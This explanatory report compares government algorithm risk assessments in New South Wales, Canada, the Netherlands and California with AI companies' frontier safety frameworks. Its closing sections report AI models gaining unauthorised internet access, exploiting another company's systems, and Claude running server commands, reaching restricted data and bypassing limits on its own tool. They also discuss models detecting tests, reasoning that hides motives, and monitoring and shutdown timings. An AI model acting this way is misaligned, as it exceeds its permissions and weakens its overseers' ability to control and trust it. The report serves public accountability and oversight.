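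The question remains open for the redesigned framework. *Building Trust in Government AI*, by CSIRO, the national research agency that helped with the redesign, describes a test on more than 2,400 AI use cases, including 20 reference cases, some of which were documented incidents. CSIRO reports that the new logic consistently identified the high-risk cases, but gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate.

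### Whether AI needs rules of its own

The argument for AI-only rules is that AI adds risks beyond those of the task itself. A learned model may act more independently than a fixed program, change after launch, and produce results that nobody can explain. It can also worsen familiar problems such as biased data. Bello y Villarino and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report* and an Australian government proposals paper for this view. On that reasoning, an AI system deserves more scrutiny than a rule-based one with the same task, and the 29 systems outside the NSW form may be less worrying than the 20 inside it.

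The point about explanation seems the strongest. A lawyer can compare a fixed rule with the statute, whereas no one could have checked Amsterdam's welfare model that way. But a readable rule helps only if someone outside the project can read it. Robodebt's rule could be explained in one sentence, and officials left it out of the proposal to cabinet.

Bello y Villarino and colleagues accept that there is a real debate about whether AI is special, but argue that most of what the forms require is useful for government systems either way. Simple programs can also use bad data and repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. The remedies are much the same, such as testing, monitoring and making someone responsible for data quality.

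They also raise practical objections to an AI-only rule. Officials may not know that a product they bought contains AI. A supplier can add AI to a simple program in an update, and the official who approves the update may not realise that it requires an assessment. The rule also gives agencies a reason to keep old rule-based software, even where a learned model would give better results.

This reply is convincing about which systems should get a first set of questions, but less convincing about giving every system the same full assessment, because assessors would have learned little about Robodebt from questions about training data and explainability. A short common form, followed by detailed questions that vary by system, would deal with most of the problem.

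Time is a weaker objection to including the 63 non-AI systems than it used to be, even though the researcher didn't consider 34 of them risky. According to Digital NSW's *AI for public servants*, the first part of the new form has 16 questions and takes 15 minutes, so screening all 63 would take about 16 hours. Under the 2024 version, full assessments of just the 29 risky systems could have taken 1,160 hours, at 40 hours each.

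### Whether the redesigned framework covers more

The study tested the 2024 framework, and the state has since changed the scope in two ways.

The framework now covers more uses of AI. The 2024 version exempted widely available commercial products that an agency used without training or customising them, and it required a full self-assessment only for systems with potentially elevated risk. According to Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, agencies must now apply the form to every use of any system containing AI, even outside a formal project. That would cover all 50 AI systems in the study, including the 30 that weren't rated as risky.

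The scope rules now exclude rule-based software more firmly. In August 2026 Digital NSW issued an AI policy that requires agencies to register every AI use case and to complete the AIAF when registration shows they need to. Gliddon (2026) reports in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* that the policy doesn't apply to standard automation that follows predefined logic and doesn't generate predictions or recommendations used in decisions. The exclusions include "deterministic rules-based processes". Under the 2024 text, an official who wanted to assess a rule-based system could at least point to the decision tree for fines, but the new policy makes such an assessment much harder to justify.

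The wording still leaves some room for argument. The prison service's decision tree follows predefined logic, but if staff use its result to decide how to classify an inmate, that result is arguably a recommendation, and the tree then meets only half of the exclusion. Most of the study's 29 systems probably remain outside the framework, and officials can now give a clearer reason for excluding them.

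The new form's design doesn't require this limit. CSIRO separates design risks, such as a lack of human control, from intrinsic risks, which exist whether AI, ordinary software or a person does the task. The intrinsic risks concern the system's purpose, whether the harm is irreversible, and who is affected. An official could answer questions about all three for the Drug Court tool without knowing what kind of software it was. CSIRO notes that the framework could extend the state's general checks on digital projects.

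Service NSW's *How we define AI*, published in July 2026, shows how one agency applies the distinction. Service NSW, which handles many of the public's dealings with the state, says it assesses all its uses of AI with the AIAF. It also says it uses no "AI-based" automated decision-making for formal decisions affecting people's rights or access to services. Its definition of automated decisions includes those that come from "rules or AI", but it gives no such assurance about decisions made by rules.

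Western Australia's form also covers rule-based automation, and iTnews' *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks* predicted that it would prompt far more assessments than NSW's. A rule like that would have reached all 49 elevated-risk systems among the 113 in the study, instead of 20.

Australia's federal government is developing one set of rules for AI and planning a separate framework for automated decisions. The AI policy requires an impact assessment before any AI use case within its scope is deployed (Digital Transformation Agency [DTA], 2026). Bello y Villarino and colleagues had warned that splitting the two would create needless complexity.

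The aged-care tool that Kate Chaney criticised shows why it could be awkward to treat systems that learned their method from data differently from those whose method a programmer wrote. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the health department received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions. Someone whose health has declined and whose funding has been cut has little reason to care which kind of system was used.

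Federal privacy law already has a test that doesn't depend on whether a system is AI. OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), from the federal information commissioner's office, explains what organisations must put in their privacy policies if they have arranged for "a computer program" to make or inform decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. The rule only requires disclosure, but an assessment could use the same test, and an official would then have to consider what the program does to people.

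## How officials fill in the forms: user studies, registers and audits

The researchers who rated the New South Wales systems had nothing to gain from a low rating. The officials who normally complete these forms know far more about their systems, but the rating affects them. Hardly anyone has observed officials filling in the forms, and the closest thing to an experiment took place in a university classroom.

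### Whether a form changes what people notice

Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, gave 38 students an 80-minute exercise in a course on the ethics of AI. The students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and one or two representatives of the users. Each team imagined that its company had developed a lifelike video chatbot. For half the teams, users could adapt the chatbot to any purpose, and for the other half it interviewed job applicants. Each team then worked through Canada's AIA, a US government form or Microsoft's form, and the students answered the same questions before and afterwards.

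Half the students changed their minds about which kind of problem was most urgent. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and their excitement fell slightly. They also gave machine-learning experts more of the responsibility for dealing with the problems. That increase was largest among those who used the Canadian form, perhaps because it had the most detailed section on safeguards.

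These numbers are only suggestive. No group spent the 80 minutes discussing the chatbot without a form, so the discussion alone may have caused some of the change. Some people also change their answer when given the same seven options twice.

The new concerns that students listed are better evidence that the forms had an effect. Five students who used Microsoft's form added stereotyping to their main worries, and nobody who used the other forms did. Several who used the US form started to worry about children. In both cases, the form included a question about the subject. So a well-chosen question gets people's attention, but the results also suggest that people may overlook a fault if the form doesn't mention it. A question about tenants with the same name would probably have made the housing office think about its matching software, but there is no reason to include one in a general form.

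The students noticed several gaps themselves. One who used the Canadian form said that no question had made the team consider accessibility, or which groups the product might harm more than others. Canada later added questions about accessibility. Another student pointed out that many safeguard questions asked only whether a procedure existed, so a company could put almost anything in its own procedure. A third complaint was that nobody could tell how the answers produced the score. One student wanted to review the finished form to see which other choices would lower the score.

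Because the chatbot was imaginary, nobody could check whether the students' answers were right. Later studies haven't checked accuracy either. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (2024) describes half-hour interviews with eight practitioners from one technology company and five compliance experts. The interviewers showed them a completed assessment of an AI meeting assistant and asked whether it contained the necessary information and would suit people in different roles. Neither question tested whether the assessment was right about the meeting assistant.

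*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that searches 2,034 past incidents for those most relevant to a new product. When 21 people familiar with AI used it to assess a product, they considered a wider range of risks than before and relied more on past incidents to justify their judgements. They also named considerations that the tool had left out, such as existing safeguards and vulnerable groups.

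An AI model compared the incidents chosen by the tool with those chosen by a simpler method, and rated the tool's as more relevant in 86% of cases. The researchers repeated the comparison on products from the following twenty months and got almost the same result. Both comparisons measured how relevant an old incident looks to a new product. They don't show that anyone foresaw what later went wrong with the product.

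A proper test seems feasible. Researchers could collect the pre-launch documents for 20 little-known government systems, half of which later failed, remove the names, and have officials fill in the form for each. If the systems that failed got no higher ratings and no more pointed answers than the rest, the form would be a poor predictor of failure.

### Pilots at fifteen Dutch public bodies

Officials have at least tried the Dutch rights assessment on real algorithms. Utrecht University, which developed it for the interior ministry, and the National ICT Guild, a government IT group, led project teams at fifteen public bodies through the questions. The Government of the Netherlands published the results in *FRAIA in Action*, an interview with Julia Straatman of the university and Giulia Bössenecker of the guild, who had both run sessions.

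Straatman said that participants were "always positively surprised" and that sceptics changed their minds during a session. People tend to be polite about a tool in front of its makers, and Straatman hoped it would become the European standard. The interview has no figure for how many of the fifteen bodies changed or dropped an algorithm, which would have been much more informative than how participants felt.

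The less flattering observations are easier to believe, because the facilitators had no reason to invent them. Organisations struggled to tell whether an algorithm needed the assessment. Many treated it as a one-off exercise, and often nobody had clear responsibility for the results. Rotterdam was an exception. It runs a short check on every algorithm to decide whether it needs a full assessment, and someone has to sign the results and answer for them.

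Bössenecker said, plausibly, that the technical, legal and other staff on a project often knew little about each other's work until the sessions brought them together. This could catch faults that no single group would notice alone, like the mismatch between ArriveCAN and the border officers' program. But these sessions had an experienced facilitator who knew when to press a point. Straatman advised organisations not to give that job to their own project manager, and an office with a deadline might well do so.

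### Two published Canadian assessments

Canada's published AIAs show what officials write when no researcher is observing them. Two of these AIAs use the same version of the form that the students used.

The employment department receives about 300,000 requests a year to recalculate unemployment benefits after new information arrives. It trained a model to predict which of the older recalculations would leave the benefit unchanged, so that the program could close those and officers could focus on the rest. The immigration department's tool handles work permit applications from people already in Canada. It uses rules written by staff, without machine learning, to confirm that routine applicants are eligible, and sends complex cases to officers. The tool can't refuse anyone, and an officer makes the final decision on every application.

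The table compares the points in the Government of Canada's assessments of the employment-insurance model and the work-permit tool.

| Question | Employment insurance | Work permits |
|---|---|---|
| Is there intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | No (0) | Yes (3) |
| Are the stakes very high? | No (0) | Yes (4) |
| Does the system make assessments that need judgement? | No (0) | Yes (4) |
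| Does it do something a human otherwise wouldn't? | No (0) | Yes (2) |
| Did a different part of the organisation develop it? | No (0) | Yes (4) |
| How long do the effects last? | Briefly (1) | Months, perhaps longer (2) |
| How large are the effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment? | Little or none for all five (5) | Little or none for all five (5) |
| How sensitive are the data? | Protected A (1) | Protected B or C (3) |
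| Does it analyse unstructured data? | No (0) | Yes (2) |
| All other questions | 23 | 23 |
| Total | 30, Level I | 52, Level II |

Both teams chose the lowest option for all five kinds of effect, so the 22-point difference comes entirely from the circumstances of each project rather than the size of the effects on people. Having one part of the immigration department build the tool and another use it added four points, as many as the very high stakes did.

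The immigration team's answers look contradictory, because a decision with very high stakes can hardly have little or no effect on someone's economic interests. The team explains that the tool can only approve applications. Apparently, the team rated the stakes of the whole work-permit decision but the effects of the tool's contribution alone. The word "decision" on the form can mean either, as it could in the Dutch case.

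The two teams also seem to have understood the question about judgement differently. Both tools sort cases so that officers spend less time on the easy ones. The employment team answered "no" for a model that predicts the result of a recalculation, while the immigration team answered "yes" for a set of fixed rules. The immigration team's cautious answer added four points to its score. The two researchers who rated systems in New South Wales had similar disagreements.

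The immigration assessment does show the value of Canada's wide scope. The department completed the form even though it stated that the tool contained no AI. Under the current policy in New South Wales, an agency could probably have skipped an assessment for such a tool.

### How the teams justified their ratings

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised another completed Canadian AIA because its yes-or-no questions left no room to elaborate and it revealed little about why the system might go wrong. The employment and immigration forms do have text boxes for explanations, but these helped only when the team had an explanation to give.

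The employment team pasted the same two sentences into six of its answers, claiming that the model would reduce the backlog and let officers concentrate on cases with a significant impact. The team used these sentences to explain why it preferred automation, why the effects would be brief and reversible, and why people's rights and dignity would hardly suffer. They explain the preference for automation reasonably well but don't address the other points.

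Its answer about money is more useful. The team wrote that the model identifies unchanged claims at a rate of 90%, and that the worst outcome would be to miss a claim that deserved a higher benefit. But the 90% could mean two things. If 90% of the claims that the model labels "no change" are unchanged, closing 100,000 of them would leave 10,000 mistakes, some of them underpayments. If the model finds 90% of all unchanged claims, the figure doesn't show how many claims it closes wrongly. A peer reviewer would probably have asked which the team meant, but Level I requires no peer review.

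The team also wrote that there were no trade-offs between clients' interests and the program's aims. Closing claims faster at the risk of underpaying some people is surely a trade-off, even if it is a good one. As safeguards, department staff check a random sample of claims, and an officer recalculates the benefit if the claimant asks. But Level I doesn't require the department to tell claimants about the model, so claimants have little reason to ask for a recalculation.

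The safeguard section has the weakness the student noticed. The employment team earned two points for having a documented process to test its data for bias, but answered that the process wasn't public. Readers therefore know that a document exists, but not whether the test is any good.

### Canada's register and the missing assessments

Many systems have no published assessment. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, counted only five published AIAs. They suggested that the directive's start date, the pandemic and a lack of awareness in departments explained the low number. Kaye reports that departments had published 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department, but gives no breakdown by risk level.

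In November 2025 the government published its first register of AI systems, with 409 entries from 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* finds few completed AIAs among the entries, and cites an earlier study in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment.

Most of the 409 systems probably don't need an AIA, so comparing that total with the 22 assessments likely makes compliance look worse than it is. About 86% of the systems are for the government's own staff, and many of these only translate, search or summarise documents. The percentages in *Bureaucratic Silences* allow a rough adjustment for this.

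| Compared with | Approximate number | 22 AIAs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All systems in the register | 409 | 5% |
| Systems that use personal information | 88 | 25% |
| Systems in production that use personal information | 34 | 65% |

The last row assumes that systems in production use personal information as often as the others. None of these shares is a compliance rate. The count of AIAs is 15 months older than the register, some AIAs cover systems that departments have since retired, and about a quarter of the entries don't specify their data. Tools for staff can also greatly affect the public. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, for example, uses 28 banks of personal information to flag high-risk travellers for its officers.

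The register is also a poor place to look for systems that escaped assessment. According to the OECD's entry on it, officials assembled this early version from existing sources, including AIAs, answers to parliamentary questions and access-to-information requests. A system that nobody had assessed or asked about could easily be missing.

The register has no entry under the name Chinook, a well-known tool that the immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa files so that officers can decide faster. The department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI, and makes no decisions itself, according to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). Neither point alone would exempt Chinook from the directive, but its age might.

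An auditor who starts from an agency's actual projects can find missing assessments more reliably. Auditors in New South Wales did this and found that two of 15 AI projects had no assessment.

### California counted none, then six

A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use or plan to use. A system counts as high-risk if it assists or replaces a human decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on someone's housing, job or credit. California tried to count these systems by asking the agencies that used them.

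For the first list, 198 of 204 agencies replied, and none reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). CalMatters (2025) cast doubt on this, pointing out that the corrections department was still using software called COMPAS to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. The employment department had paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays after software gave applicants fraud scores, and the state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The employment department refused to say whether it still used the software, so its report of no high-risk systems might have been true that year.

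Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said that agencies had to interpret the law themselves and that the technology department relied on them to report accurately. Two researchers later asked for the data behind the list. In CalMatters' *California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they write that they received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency.

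The second list, in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), was different.

| | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| Agencies asked | 204 | 182 |
| Agencies that replied | 198 | 175 |
| High-risk systems in use | 0 | 6 |
| Agencies that withdrew an entry | Not applicable | 6 |

KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the technology department credited the increase to more thorough checks, including meetings with agencies. But the department said it met with the agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Those meetings could clarify or remove an entry, but they couldn't reveal a system that another agency never mentioned. The increase more likely came from agencies changing their answers, perhaps because reporters had named their systems in the meantime.

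Some of the withdrawals were probably right. One concerned a tool that the finance department used to analyse bills, a task that involves no decisions about individuals.

The corrections department first listed no high-risk systems and later listed three, although both lists quote the same legal definition. One of the three seems hard to overlook for anyone who had read that definition. It calculates a score from 1 to 5 from a person's age, gender and criminal record. Anyone who scores 5 is barred from two programs that prepare prisoners for release and faces stricter supervision on parole. The department can't change an automated score on appeal, so the person has to go to the county that supplied the criminal record.

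The second list is probably still incomplete. The two researchers name a system that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people and a model that scores people on the state's low-income health insurance. They oppose this whole approach to regulation, but their examples are specific enough for the state to check. The technology department also suggests that tax systems fall outside the law because tax isn't among the areas the law names. But the law introduces those areas with "including", so a tax decision with a legal effect might well count.

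The survey in New South Wales worked better because agencies had to list all their automated systems and outsiders rated them. California asked agencies to list only the systems they considered high-risk, so if an agency wrongly decided that a system was not high-risk, the list had no entry for anyone to examine.

### Why a low rating is attractive

An official who gives a system a high risk rating takes on the same extra work and scrutiny as one who calls a system AI, and may delay the launch. The people who benefit are mostly strangers who will never know that the system could have harmed them. If a low rating is wrong, the harm may appear years later, after the official has moved to another job.

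While California was reporting no high-risk systems, legislative staff estimated that a bill requiring agencies to assess similar systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, according to CalMatters. An agency that reports having such a system might have to pay part of that cost.

Officials risk little by rating a system too low. Canada's general compliance rules allow sanctions as severe as financial penalties for individuals, but Bitar and colleagues wrote that the Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive. California's law has no penalty for an agency that fails to report a system.

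None of this proves that officials deliberately choose low ratings. Busy people misreading a vague law could also explain California's zeros more simply, and the fact that six agencies at first reported too much suggests confusion. The two explanations call for different remedies. Clear examples of what counts would help confused officials, but officials who want a low rating would only learn how to word their answers.

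Banks have a similar conflict of interest. International capital rules let some of them estimate the risk of their own loans, and a lower estimate lets a bank hold less capital. But a supervisor has to approve the bank's models first. Canadian departments don't have to consult the Secretariat on an AIA or get its approval. A Secretariat official told Kaye that assessments tend to be stronger when departments do consult his team.

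### What outsiders have learned from published forms

The forms have been most useful to people outside government. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, relies on the immigration department's AIAs as the main public source about the systems that affect his clients. The department published one AIA with an analysis of how a tool for youth work permits affects different groups. Lawyers learned from the analysis that travel history, country of origin and requests for medical examinations influence how the tool sorts applicants. They had asked for such analyses before, with little success.

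Applicants seem to get less from the forms. Das and colleagues compared the AIA for a tool that sorts visitor-visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The official documents emphasised safeguards and limited effects, while the applicants wrote about waiting and uncertainty and compared cases to guess how the department decides. People who post about their visas have probably had more trouble than most, so their accounts don't show how common the problems are.

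They do point to a missing question about waiting times. None of the five kinds of effect in the table above mentions waiting, although a tool that fast-tracks some applications may affect people mainly through how long they wait. The immigration team expected its work-permit tool to speed up every application, because officers would have more time for the complex ones. That may be right, but the team gave no processing times to support it.

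Anyone can now ask the department for those times, or ask the employment department what its 90% figure means, because both published their answers. The agencies that answered "no" to California gave the public no details to ask about.

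## What this implies for AI companies that grade their own models

The companies that build the most capable AI models also assess how dangerous those models are. Each publishes a frontier safety framework, which sets out how it tests its models and what safeguards they need. The frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The three frameworks discussed here are from Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

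AI companies that grade their own models are in much the same position as the housing office with its rent program. The staff who know a model best work for the company that wants to sell it, and a high risk rating means delay and expense for that company. The company decides in advance which dangers to look for. It also relies on safeguards that may not work as described, as the Canadian agency did when it assumed that a border officer could correct ArriveCAN's errors.

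### How the three frameworks work

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people who have basic technical training, and the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons. The third covers models with enough access and independence that they could plausibly sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. The fourth covers models that automate AI research or greatly speed it up.

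For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry standard is generally stricter, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone, because less careful competitors might then set the pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026 it has promised a delay only when it has a clear lead in building highly capable models, or when every competitor with such models can show that they are safe. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies.

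Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, estimating the risk that remains after safeguards. New South Wales asked its officials for the same judgement in 2022. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development should continue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, normally hear about the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway.

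OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would extend the framework, but it was still using these levels when it released a new model in September.

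Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, and the company tests its models for early warnings that they are approaching one. The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels in some areas. According to ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable, before a model can go into broad use. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement, but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement.

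### The five conditions applied to the companies

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Catastrophic risks from released models, and from internal ones that add significant risk | Three kinds of ability | Severe risks in listed areas |
| Level | Staff judge whether the evidence crosses a threshold | Staff assign High or Critical | Staff compare the model with tracked and critical levels |
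| Question | Specific about dangerous abilities, and covers sabotage | Specific about dangerous abilities, less so about misbehaviour | Specific about dangerous abilities, and covers misbehaviour |
| Answer | Mostly the company's own tests | Mostly the company's own tests | Mostly the company's own tests |
| Consequence | Planned safeguards and a published report; a delay is mandatory only in special cases | Safeguards before release, and during development at Critical | Approval by an internal body before broad release |

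The companies do better than the governments on the question condition. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. Testers can give a model that task and see how far it gets. The Canadian form has nothing as specific about how a benefits program might go wrong.

But a capability threshold, much like the NSW chatbot's high rating, measures how much is at stake if something goes wrong. A dangerous ability isn't itself a failure mode, since a model might be able to attack a power station and never try, while a weaker model might do something harmful that nobody asked for. To learn whether something will go wrong, a company also has to test how the model behaves and whether its safeguards hold.

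Scope is a weakness here too, though for a different reason than in New South Wales. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's framework covers a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that it is measurable. This limits the framework to questions testers can answer, but it could leave out a serious danger that nobody knows how to measure.

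Companies also disagree about which risks to assess. OpenAI stopped tracking its models' ability to persuade in April 2025, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. A model unusually good at manipulating people would therefore face a dedicated threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

The consequences have changed as well. Before the 2025 revision, OpenAI had said it wouldn't release any model above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 it released a model that it had rated Critical two days earlier. The two labels aren't directly comparable, because Critical describes what a model can do before safeguards. But the decision to release now depends much more on whether the safeguards work, and AI Lab Watch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) that the framework didn't specify how sure the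 company had to be that they did.

### What happens when the result is uncertain

Canada and New South Wales gave officials opposite instructions for questions they couldn't answer, and the companies have handled doubt in both ways.

| Who is unsure | What happens | Effect of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian department | It chooses the lowest-scoring answer | Less protection |
| A New South Wales agency in 2024 | It assumes that the risk is elevated | More protection |
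| OpenAI, on cybersecurity in August 2026 | It acted as if the model were Critical | More protection |
| Anthropic, on AI research in August 2026 | It treated the threshold as not met | No added protection |
| Google DeepMind | It applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold | Some protection in advance |

OpenAI was preparing to release a model called Astra. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after tests over the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and extended its monitoring to everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical.

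The cautious rule gave OpenAI 25 days of stricter security. Under the Canadian instruction, Astra would have kept its lower rating until someone proved that it deserved a higher one. But "cannot rule out" is a flexible standard, because a company has to decide how much doubt justifies a higher rating, and it could decide differently when a release is more urgent.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if AI could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, the effective computing power behind its models normally grows 9-fold in a year, so at double the pace it would grow 81-fold.

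In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted version and calculated that the company's own figures implied 1.97. In Anthropic's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would multiply computing power by about 76, compared with 81 at a factor of two. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

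A New South Wales official in the same position would have had to assume the worst. Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before the date METR considered. It explained that steady progress would not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. That makes sense, because the threshold is supposed to detect research that keeps speeding up. Anthropic also listed the change publicly. But it could redefine the threshold when it was this close to reaching it, and no Canadian department has that power over the AIA.

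Anthropic eventually took the cautious view, disclosing in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall progress. In an assessment published the day before, it had written that it did not think its newest model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the assessment was about a single model, while the filing was about the direction of the company's research.

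Anthropic's policy requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the report's public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. If the company has crossed the threshold but no existing model has, a review may depend on the trust requesting one. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

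### GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's September pause

Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI found the problem itself, before any customer could use it.

The company asked a relevant question, got an unwelcome answer and gave up a launch because of it. None of the government cases went this well. The warning signs weren't entirely new. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

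Alignment isn't one of the three abilities that OpenAI's framework tracks, so a capability threshold alone would not have stopped the release. OpenAI probably also found the delay easier to accept because it had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and still had a new model to sell. A shelved model proves that the tests can catch a problem, but doesn't show how many they miss.

In a less flattering example, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

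OpenAI had written about this danger a month before, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It described new controls to isolate its riskier research from the internet, designed so that a single breach would not be enough for a model to get unauthorised access. OpenAI had only started to introduce some of its stronger requirements, so the model may have been running somewhere they didn't yet apply. Either way, a reader of the August text would have underestimated the risk of this kind of failure.

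The August text was a response to an earlier failure, in which other OpenAI models had exploited systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. The ArriveCAN assessment similarly covered the certificate reader but not the quarantine rules, and in both cases people examined one part of the system carefully and assumed too much about the rest.

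OpenAI acted on these failures faster than most of the governments did. It had already paused some training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern appearing in the monitoring system. If the alert was among the most serious, staff were expected to pause the work unless they established within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so a model could have kept running for about an hour.

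By November the company had automated part of this. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and the system automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has got online, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Once someone orders a halt, the model's output stops within 35 seconds. This is an improvement, but the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes someone to notice the problem.

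The episode also suggests that an assessment before release comes too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. Canadian departments already have to complete an AIA before they build a system.

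### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken actions on real websites and servers that it should not have. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

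Two months earlier, Anthropic had been more confident in its safeguards than OpenAI was. It argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its protections held, and cited its 186-page risk assessment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had concluded that the expected harm from known misalignment was low and that the company could probably prevent a catastrophe.

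The October cases don't disprove these conclusions, which were about severe harm, and submitting a form falls far short of that. But the August report had also listed isolating models during training and testing as one of the company's barriers, and some tests evidently still gave models access to the live web. As with Robodebt's right of appeal, a safeguard existed but didn't cover the cases where people would need it.

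Anthropic also had earlier warnings. It had reported more serious cybersecurity incidents on 30 July and 9 September, so the October report was its third in ten weeks. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This is a strong response because it removes the danger instead of adding another check, but it would have been more useful in July.

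The company, not the owners of the websites, disclosed these cases, in a series of reports it publishes in addition to the Risk Reports its policy requires. A framework limited to catastrophic risk could have left them out, even though small incidents are the best available evidence of whether the safeguards against large ones work.

### Where the comparison with government forms fails

The biggest difference is that AI companies run experiments. The people responsible for Robodebt never checked a proper sample of debts against payslips, whereas an AI company can give a model thousands of tasks and record what it does. Measurements are harder to distort than written answers on a self-assessment form, but Amsterdam's careful tests of its welfare model still failed to predict how it would treat new applicants.

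AI companies also have a problem that Amsterdam didn't, because a language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations of its August report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. OpenAI monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's motives.

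The companies also use their models to help with the assessment. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. Using models this way may well catch errors that people would miss, but it also gives a misbehaving model a chance to influence the evidence about itself, a danger that Anthropic describes in its policy. Robodebt did not pose this danger because it could not alter its own assessment.

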